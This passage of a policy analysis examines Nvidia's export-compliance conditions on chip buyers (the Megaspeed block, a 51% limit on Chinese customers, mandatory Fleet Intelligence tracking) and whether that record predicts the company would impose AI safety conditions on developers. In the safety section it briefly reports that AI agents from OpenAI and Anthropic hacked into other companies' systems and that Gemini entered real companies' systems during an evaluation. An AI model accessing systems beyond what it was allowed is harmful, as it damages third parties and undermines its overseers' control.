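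Export law gave Nvidia good reason to stop selling to Megaspeed, although Teter calls the block "voluntary". No government list barred the sales until 23 November 2026, when Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, 17 months after Nvidia had. But under BIS guidance quoted in Warren's letter of June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), an exporter who proceeds despite unexplained red flags risks being treated as having known about a violation. BIS had added a red flag in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*: supplying a data centre, wherever located, that trains AI models for companies headquartered in China. Investigators questioned a Megaspeed executive a month later, so Nvidia's lawyers had reason to worry about existing law even if they didn't expect a new one.

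Nvidia was more lenient with Super Micro, which builds servers around its chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, over the alleged diversion of servers worth $510 million. Nvidia still listed the company as a partner in June, according to Warren's letter. The charges were against individuals, so Nvidia may have seen no reason to punish the whole company. But dropping a major server maker would have cost Nvidia much more than dropping one cloud company. These two cases aren't enough to tell which consideration mattered more.

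### Limits on cloud companies

In 2026 Nvidia cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half and introduced stricter compliance checks, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Without knowing which companies lost approval, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia lost many sales as a result. Removing 50 firms that had each ordered one server would reduce sales less than removing one large buyer such as Megaspeed.

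That summer, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Standard noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report about the rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers passed on the requirement by word of mouth, and the company doesn't appear to have put it in any official document.

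Nvidia responded to the report by saying that US policy encourages every cloud company "to win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with a limit on Chinese customers. Perhaps Nvidia wanted its customers to obey the limit but did not want to have to defend it in Beijing.

A spoken rule is also hard to apply consistently. TechRadar describes the 51% as a share of revenue in one place and of services in another, which can give different results. Suppose a cloud company rents 40 of its 100 chips to Chinese customers, who pay twice as much per chip as everyone else. The Chinese share is 40% by chips but about 57% by revenue, so the company passes by the first measure and fails by the second. Nvidia's sales staff could choose whichever measure suited them, and nobody outside Nvidia could check.

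The limit seemed to worry customers. A representative of a Singapore-based cloud company said it would "definitely hurt business" if strictly implemented, and that finding enough customers outside America had become difficult. If such companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would lose sales too, unless it had other buyers waiting.

In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, to become Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Enrolment was still optional for everyone else, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would need to enrol to keep their status.

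The GAIN AI Act would have regulated this kind of preferred access. Nvidia had resisted a legal duty to favour American buyers, but it was willing to give priority to customers that accepted its own terms.

### The announcement of 30 November

Nvidia then made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for all neoclouds based outside the United States. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the announcement came the day before Huang's closed-door session in Congress. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would check locations during BIS audits.

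Nvidia also announced changes to its own organisation. A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board, and Nvidia is considering external candidates. A new vice president will lead a team that assesses the national security risks of "products, services and customers", Business Standard reported. The board had already created a committee on 17 November to oversee export compliance. It has three directors, will meet at least quarterly and will hire outside experts, according to Nvidia. These changes might help the company catch another case like Megaspeed sooner, but they don't require anything of buyers.

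Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia gave a figure of more than 100,000 tracked chips without saying how many should be covered, so nobody can calculate the rate of coverage. For comparison, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong that same month. Nvidia's figure also doesn't show how many of the tracked chips are in countries where smugglers operate. If most belong to well-run companies that installed the software to spot overheating servers, they were never likely to be smuggled.

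The requirement also applies only to "neoclouds". In 2025 Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips after signing a Shanghai AI start-up as a client, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. A telecoms company that rents out AI chips as a sideline might not count as a neocloud, depending on how Nvidia defines the term.

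The table lists the conditions in order. Nvidia has confirmed only the first and the last.

| Date | Condition | Who is covered | Written or not | Penalty | Source quality | Legal or political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | No sales | Megaspeed | On an internal list, secret until November 2026 | Loss of supply, though shipments reportedly continued | Confirmed by Nvidia | Investigators question a Megaspeed executive; new BIS red flags; Chip Security Act just introduced |
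| 2026, month unclear | Stricter checks to stay on the approved-buyer list, which shrinks by more than half | Chip buyers in Asia | No published criteria | Loss of approval | Press reports | Smuggling prosecutions |
| Summer 2026 | At least 51% of services sold to non-Chinese customers | Cloud companies worldwide, future contracts only | Spoken | None specified | Anonymous sources; Nvidia neither confirms nor denies | BIS guidance of 31 May; House has passed the Remote Access Security Act |
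| Reported early November 2026 | Fleet Intelligence needed for partner status | Cloud companies in Southeast Asia | Unclear | No partner status or preferred access | Anonymous sources | Tracking bill moving with the defence bill; press reports on Megaspeed |
| 30 November 2026 | Fleet Intelligence compulsory | Neoclouds based outside the US | Publicly announced, contract terms unpublished | None disclosed | Nvidia's own announcement | Remote-access rule in force; three bills pending; Huang testifies the next day |

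### What the law required by then

Two government steps in 2026 changed which of these conditions were voluntary. Under BIS's guidance of 31 May on Chinese-headquartered companies, a company such as Alibaba could not avoid the controls by having a Singapore subsidiary buy the servers. But the subsidiary could still rent computing power from a company like Megaspeed, which would own the servers.

The remote-access rule of November addressed renting, through its customer checks and its limit of about 750 H100s. National Law Review explains how the limit works in practice:

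- An operator can't split 2,000 chips among three buildings to stay below the limit, because the rule adds up linked data centres that share computing resources.
- Renting through a middleman counts as well.

- Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027.

The rule also requires a licence when a company uses remote access to train models that it supplies to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day. It separately requires a licence for countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The Vanguard USA lists five such countries but omits the United Arab Emirates, which Holland & Knight's summary included.

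BIS may not have had the authority to issue this rule. WilmerHale explains that BIS had earlier pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rented computing. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

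BIS now also claims that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS argues that a 2023 ban on exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China has always covered rented computing. Few people seem to have read the ban that way. Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the Indosat deal was legal, and BIS itself had once advised that providing computing power fell outside its rules.

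If BIS is right about the 2023 rule, Nvidia's 51% requirement was weaker than the law, because it let cloud companies sell up to 49% of their services to customers they were not allowed to serve. But Nvidia's intentions are better judged by what people believed the law to be in the summer of 2026, and by that standard the company was asking for more than the law required.

### What went further than the law

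After the remote-access rule came into force, Nvidia's 51% limit was stricter than the law only for small operators. If the rule counts all Chinese customers together and Nvidia measures the 51% in chips, the two limits are equal for a neocloud with about 1,500 H100s. A neocloud with 10,000 could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, but the law would require a licence for more than about 750. For a neocloud with 1,000, Nvidia's limit is 490, which is stricter than the law.

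The tracking requirement went beyond the law, because the remote-access rule doesn't require location software. But a location check doesn't show who is renting a chip, so a neocloud that installs Fleet Intelligence still has to find out who its customers are, and Nvidia still has to ask about them.

Nvidia promised to implement the remote-access rule "worldwide", but the rule already applies to data centres everywhere, so the company was only promising to comply. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment, so the inspections were not a new condition either.

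The reported halt in shipments to Southeast Asia is harder to classify. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. All four are on the new list of countries that need licences, so a supplier without licences would have had to stop most deliveries anyway. If Nvidia also stopped deliveries to American companies' data centres there, which the rule exempts, it did more than it had to. Singh reported that Nvidia's resellers told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers altogether. This went further than the law, which allows some rentals without a licence. The resellers may have found a total ban easier to check than a limit of 750 chips.

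Nvidia's support for a law to authorise the remote-access rule is a real concession, though not a condition on buyers. Nvidia could have argued in court that BIS lacked the authority to issue the rule, but it backed legislation that would remove that argument. It may have calculated that suing the government in the month its chief executive was due to testify would be a disaster, or it may have wanted its competitors to face the same restrictions. Either way, its support is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppliers will resist every condition that reduces their sales.

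### Was Nvidia trying to head off a law?

Under the pre-emption model, a supplier adopts a voluntary measure when doing so makes a costly law sufficiently less likely. The tracking conditions seem to fit this model well. Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia launched it in December 2025, just after Congress left chip curbs out of the defence bill. Nvidia reportedly made using it a condition of partnership in one region when a tracking bill was advancing again, then extended the requirement to foreign neoclouds everywhere once Congress was close to acting.

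However, Nvidia kept the Megaspeed block secret for 17 months, so the block can't have made lawmakers or the public less keen on a law. That period included the autumn of 2025, when Nvidia was fighting the GAIN AI Act and could have cited the block as proof that it policed its own customers. Publicising it would have undermined the company's claim that there was no diversion, so Nvidia may have had to choose between the two arguments. Fear of prosecution, possibly together with a real wish not to supply smugglers, explains the block better than a desire to head off a law.

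The 51% limit has the same problem, since Nvidia didn't announce it or confirm it when the press found out. The company could have told officials privately. But if Nvidia expected new restrictions on remote access, it would also have had reason to reduce its customers' dependence on Chinese clients in advance, so that fewer customers would be in trouble when the rule arrived. It would have had that reason even with no hope of stopping the rule.

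The November announcement is the most likely example of pre-emption because Nvidia made it publicly and aimed it at Washington. But it may have come too late to stop the Chip Security Act. In the model, a measure matters only to the extent that it changes a law's chances of passing, and a promise made when negotiators have nearly finished may not change them much. Nvidia could still have hoped to influence how the Commerce Department would apply the law, for instance by getting Fleet Intelligence accepted as a way to comply.

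Congress wasn't the only source of pressure. In the three weeks before the announcement, Huang resigned and returned, BIS issued its rule, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, and Bloomberg reported the find in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware reported that S&P Global Ratings had also warned it might downgrade Nvidia's credit rating by a notch, partly over the diversion allegations. Any of these could have persuaded a board to tighten controls, regardless of the defence bill. The scandal over Huang's private life made all of this more urgent, but it doesn't show what conditions Nvidia would have set without it.

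The record therefore supports a broader version of the pressure reading than the model's. Nvidia's conditions generally became stricter as its legal and political troubles grew, but the threat of prosecution under existing law seems to have mattered at least as much as the threat of new laws. The Megaspeed block gives the bad-law reading some support, because Nvidia imposed it on a major customer without publicity or an explicit order. That support would be much stronger if the $800 million in hardware had not reached the customer anyway.

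### Other suppliers

All of these conditions are Nvidia's, and they are weak evidence of how AMD, Intel, Broadcom or Google would treat their customers. Any of those companies that exports chips covered by the remote-access rule must make the same customer checks as Nvidia, but none of them has to require location software.

Their businesses also differ in ways that affect what they could ask of buyers. AMD and Intel, like Nvidia, sell chips through server makers, but they have a smaller share of the AI chip market, so a buyer that disliked their terms could more easily go elsewhere. Broadcom helps a few large companies design their own chips, so it can know its direct customers well without knowing who will eventually use the chips. Google rents out its TPUs through its own cloud service, so it can write conditions into its contracts with users and cut off anyone who breaks them.

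Competition from AMD could also show how many sales Nvidia is willing to lose to keep a condition. If a Malaysian neocloud refused to install Fleet Intelligence and bought AMD chips instead, Nvidia would have to decide whether to keep the condition or drop it to try to win back the customer.

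## Does the record carry over to conditions about AI safety?

The export measures that Nvidia fought, and the conditions it has set on its own customers, mostly concerned who gets chips, where the chips are and who uses them. A safety condition would govern how a customer trains, tests or releases its AI models. Such a condition would affect a supplier's interests differently, so the supplier's record on exports may be a poor guide to how it would respond to one.

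### What changes when the condition is about safety

The most obvious change is the buyers. Export conditions mostly threaten sales in China and Southeast Asia. A condition on developers of the most capable models would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and to the American cloud companies that supply some of them with computing. Losing one of these would hurt Nvidia far more than losing Megaspeed did. Some could also leave more easily, because Google has its TPUs and Amazon has its Trainium chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) notes that smaller buyers running open models have no such alternative. The larger potential loss and the ease with which some buyers could leave make a supplier less willing to set conditions.

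Nvidia also invests in its customers. It has put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, and in August 2026 it disclosed a $21 billion holding in SpaceX, according to The Star's *Nvidia backs OpenAI in massive Ohio AI hub* (2026). Under a September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt of data centres came into use (NVIDIA, 2025). An investor that pays in stages can attach conditions to each payment, and a shareholder has reason to worry about a disaster at a company it partly owns. But a shareholder also profits when the company grows quickly. And if Nvidia set safety conditions for all its customers, developers it had not invested in might suspect that the conditions favoured those it had.

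Nvidia has a commercial reason to dislike anything that slows its customers down. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers take longer between models and let outside evaluators check their training. Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026) points out that each month of delay in training delays chip purchases by a month. If a developer ordered a batch of chips every 13 months instead of every 12, its yearly purchases would fall by about 8%. Nvidia could probably sell one customer's unwanted chips to someone else, but not if the whole industry slowed. Infobae reported that within days the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also said the industry should go more slowly. Some of Nvidia's customers were asking for more restraint than Nvidia wanted.

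Safety is also harder to check than location. Timing signals can narrow down where a chip is, but no similar measurement shows that a company tested a model properly. A supplier could easily see whether a customer had published a safety framework, and an evaluator could confirm that the customer had given it access. Knowing whether the tests would have caught a dangerous ability is much harder. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

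This makes a supplier less willing to set a demanding condition, since people could blame it if a customer it had approved then caused an accident. It may make a supplier more willing to set a vague condition, which costs little and looks responsible. A supplier can, however, identify its largest American customers more easily than it can find every smuggler. Huang told senators that Nvidia's sprawling supply chain made it difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where its chips end up, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. But OpenAI and Meta don't hide behind shell companies.

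Finally, no export law would require a safety condition, so Nvidia couldn't tell an unhappy customer that Washington had imposed it. Nvidia had legal reasons to stop selling to Megaspeed, but no export rule makes it responsible for a customer that tests its models carelessly. An American developer might also complain to the antitrust authorities that Nvidia was abusing its dominant position, and AMD would be free to sell chips without the condition.

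On the other hand, a supplier that writes its own safety condition doesn't have to sign certificates that a regulator could dispute. If that risk was Nvidia's real reason for objecting to the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia should find its own condition easier to accept. But the lack of legal liability probably matters more, because liability seems to have caused Nvidia's clearest refusal to sell.

### One condition under three readings

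Suppose Nvidia required every customer receiving more than 50,000 of its chips a year, whether directly or through a cloud company, to publish a safety framework and let outside evaluators examine the customer's most capable models before release. The framework would state which dangerous abilities the customer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A customer that refused would get no more chips until it complied.

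The largest American developers would find the first requirement easy, because California's SB 53 already obliges them to publish such frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Admitting evaluators would be a bigger demand, though several developers have already promised to do it. For those companies, the main change would be that they could lose chips if they broke their promise.

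Announcing the condition would therefore cost Nvidia little, but enforcing it might be expensive. Suppose a customer buys 100,000 chips a quarter and Nvidia makes $15,000 profit on each. If the customer turns the evaluators away and Nvidia withholds one quarter's delivery, $1.5 billion of profit is at risk. Nvidia could lose most of that if chips were plentiful, but little during a shortage, when other buyers would take the chips.

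| Reading | No law pending | A law likely | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | No condition, or one that large buyers already meet | Praise for the buyers' own promises, with no threat to withhold chips | Expressions of concern, while deliveries continue unless the authorities step in |
| Bad law | Possibly a condition, especially for buyers the supplier has reason to worry about | The same condition, while the supplier lobbies against faults in the bill | No deliveries to the developer responsible until evaluators report, whether or not Congress acts |
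| Pressure | No condition | A public condition for all large buyers, weaker than the bill | A stricter condition, announced quickly, that lapses if Congress loses interest |

The bad-law predictions depend on the supplier caring about safety. If it doesn't, it would behave much as the unwillingness reading predicts, even if its objections to bad laws are sincere.

A serious incident would give a supplier new information about a customer and also make a law more likely, so both the bad-law and pressure readings predict a response, though of different kinds. A supplier worried about the danger would focus on the developer whose model caused the incident, perhaps without publicity, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, while one worried about Congress would announce a measure that applied to all its customers.

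The events of 2026 partly test whether the record carries over to safety conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, but said the model stopped each time it recognised that the companies were real (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Nvidia's best-documented response was to support an accord on how developers should control their own models. That fits the unwillingness and pressure readings better than the bad-law reading. But these incidents were far from catastrophic. Supply contracts are also mostly confidential, so outsiders might not know if Nvidia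 had set a condition privately.

Nvidia has also been under less political pressure over AI safety than over China. Lawmakers proposed many AI bills in 2025 but had passed none by early December, the Los Angeles Times reported. At the Senate hearing a year later, Republicans broke with Trump to attack Huang over China, but Trump sides with Huang against slowing AI development. Trump phoned him on stage at an investors' conference in September 2026 and said "we're not going to let it happen", referring to a slowdown. Huang agreed, according to Infobae. A supplier that acted only under pressure would have had more reason to track its chips than to ask about safety tests.

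### What suppliers have said and signed

In December 2025, the week he criticised the GAIN AI Act in Washington, Huang warned that "state-by-state AI regulation would drag this industry into a halt" (TechRadar). He could have objected to a patchwork of state laws while supporting a single federal one. But according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), by September 2026 he wanted no new AI laws. That position is harder to explain as an objection to how particular laws were drafted.

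Huang's remarks on slowing down are less consistent. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He then told CBS News that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030, and that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". He added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe, according to the Free Press Journal. The remarks are compatible if each company judges its own safety and goes as fast as that judgement allows. On that view, though, the developer decides when to stop, and a supplier has no obvious reason to interfere.

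On 29 September 2026 Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes a one-page document under which companies that develop and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) should:

- monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats;
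- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord carries no penalties, and no government agency supervises it. It doesn't define who counts as independent or require companies to publish the audits. The steps could still be turned into law, and the signatories committed to them whether or not that happens, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

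As summarized here, the accord does not require Nvidia to ask anything of the companies that buy its chips. Yeni Şafak mentions customers only among the people the measures should reassure. Nvidia also develops AI models, so the commitments could apply to it as a developer if those count as frontier models.

Still, the accord makes the hypothetical condition look less far-fetched. Five other companies that develop frontier models, several of them large buyers of Nvidia's chips, have agreed to admit outside evaluators. Nvidia could have promised to sell large numbers of chips only to companies that kept this commitment. According to a Politico report cited by Stan, Huang helped win the AI developers' support for the accord, so he was willing to persuade his customers to accept safety commitments. But Nvidia lost no sales by persuading them, and Huang's opposition to new AI laws suggests he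 may have seen the accord as an alternative to legislation.

Nvidia had made a similar pledge before, as one of the eight companies in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those commitments, which included testing before release, also concerned the companies' own AI systems.

Some of Nvidia's licences come closer to setting a safety condition. The licence for its Cosmos models, released in January 2025, automatically ended a user's rights if the user bypassed a model's safety guardrails. This was a real condition on how people deploy AI, and no export rule required it. But the models were free to download, so Nvidia lost no chip sales by setting it. In the licence for CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on Nvidia's chips, the company warns that it has not tested CUDA for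 systems whose failure could endanger lives. That clause mainly protects Nvidia from lawsuits. Nvidia could use the CUDA licence to set a real safety condition for almost everyone who uses its chips, much as it used the GeForce driver licence to restrict gaming cards.

In his written testimony to the Senate, Huang mentions AI safety only when arguing that open models help researchers examine and improve it. Nvidia made the same argument in a letter it signed with 24 other companies in July 2026. Open models also create demand for chips from buyers who have no models of their own, so this safety argument also favors Nvidia's sales. Safety and sales might conflict if a condition required buyers to control what happened to a model after release, which the developer of an open model can't do.

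There is less evidence about other chip suppliers. AMD's Lisa Su attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, Hindustan Times reported. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder didn't sign either. The accord is for frontier developers, so Su may have thought it didn't apply to her company. Google is the only other signatory that designs AI chips and supplies them to outside customers. Overall, the evidence is thin, consisting of a few interviews, short voluntary pledges and some licence terms, and most of it concerns one company.

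### Proposals to screen customers for safety

Most proposals for screening customers on safety grounds have targeted cloud companies. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two AI policy researchers, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks on anyone using more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers. A cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, which the researchers saw as an advantage over controlling chip sales. Nvidia loses most of its control over a chip when it sells it, and the company has argued strongly against kill switches. If a customer broke a safety condition, Nvidia could withhold the next order but could not shut off the chips it had already delivered.

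California came close to adopting such checks in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask whether a customer intended to train one of the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down that customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Google, which rents out its TPUs, opposed it, but Google also develops models, and the bill's main duties fell on model developers. Its opposition is therefore weak evidence of how it viewed the screening clause.

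Microsoft was more open to regulation. In a May 2023 policy paper, it proposed government licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them, along with know-your-customer duties. This shows some willingness to screen customers, but under a law that would also bind competitors, much like employers' support for compulsory accident compensation in 1910.

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, was more sceptical at a Senate hearing that September. He said that no company controls a chokepoint in AI development, because developers abroad could turn to other suppliers, and he called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He was not answering a specific proposal for screening, but Nvidia could reject one on the same grounds, arguing that it wouldn't work and that the danger isn't real.

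### Whether the export record predicts resistance

The best argument that the record carries over is that suppliers resisted export conditions, which were easier to accept than safety conditions would be. Both parties in Congress wanted to keep chips from China's military, and export law gave Nvidia a reason to check its buyers. Some of the checks would have lost Nvidia few legitimate sales. Nvidia still left its location software optional for almost a year and required it only under heavy pressure. A safety condition would affect more valuable customers, have less legal backing, and face a president who opposes slowing AI development. If Nvidia was slow to act against suspected smugglers, it seems unlikely to withhold chips from OpenAI over a disputed safety test.

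Chipmakers may find it easier to announce a safety condition than a tracking condition. A developer can publish a safety framework, admit outside evaluators and keep buying chips, as several have already said they will, whereas a smuggler can't comply with tracking and stay in business. The argument is weaker for enforcement, because developers that accept outside evaluators may still object to a supplier deciding whether they have done enough, especially one that owns shares in their competitors.

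The best argument that the export record predicts little is that Nvidia's reasons for resisting export rules don't apply directly to a condition it wrote itself for American developers. Nvidia feared losing Chinese customers to Huawei, and it worried that foreign buyers would distrust American tracking and that the government would decide who got chips first. On this view, Nvidia's fight over the GAIN AI Act is weak evidence of how it would behave on AI safety.

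Some of those reasons have close equivalents, however. Google's and Amazon's chips could replace Huawei's as the alternative for customers who dislike the terms. Nvidia wants to decide for itself who gets chips, so it would also be reluctant to commit in advance to refusing a customer. And a slowdown in training would threaten its sales more broadly than most export controls do. These parallels make resistance more likely than the restaurant comparison suggests, but they depend on what Nvidia would lose from a safety condition, and the export campaigns provide little evidence of that. Huang's few remarks on slowing AI development are more direct evidence.
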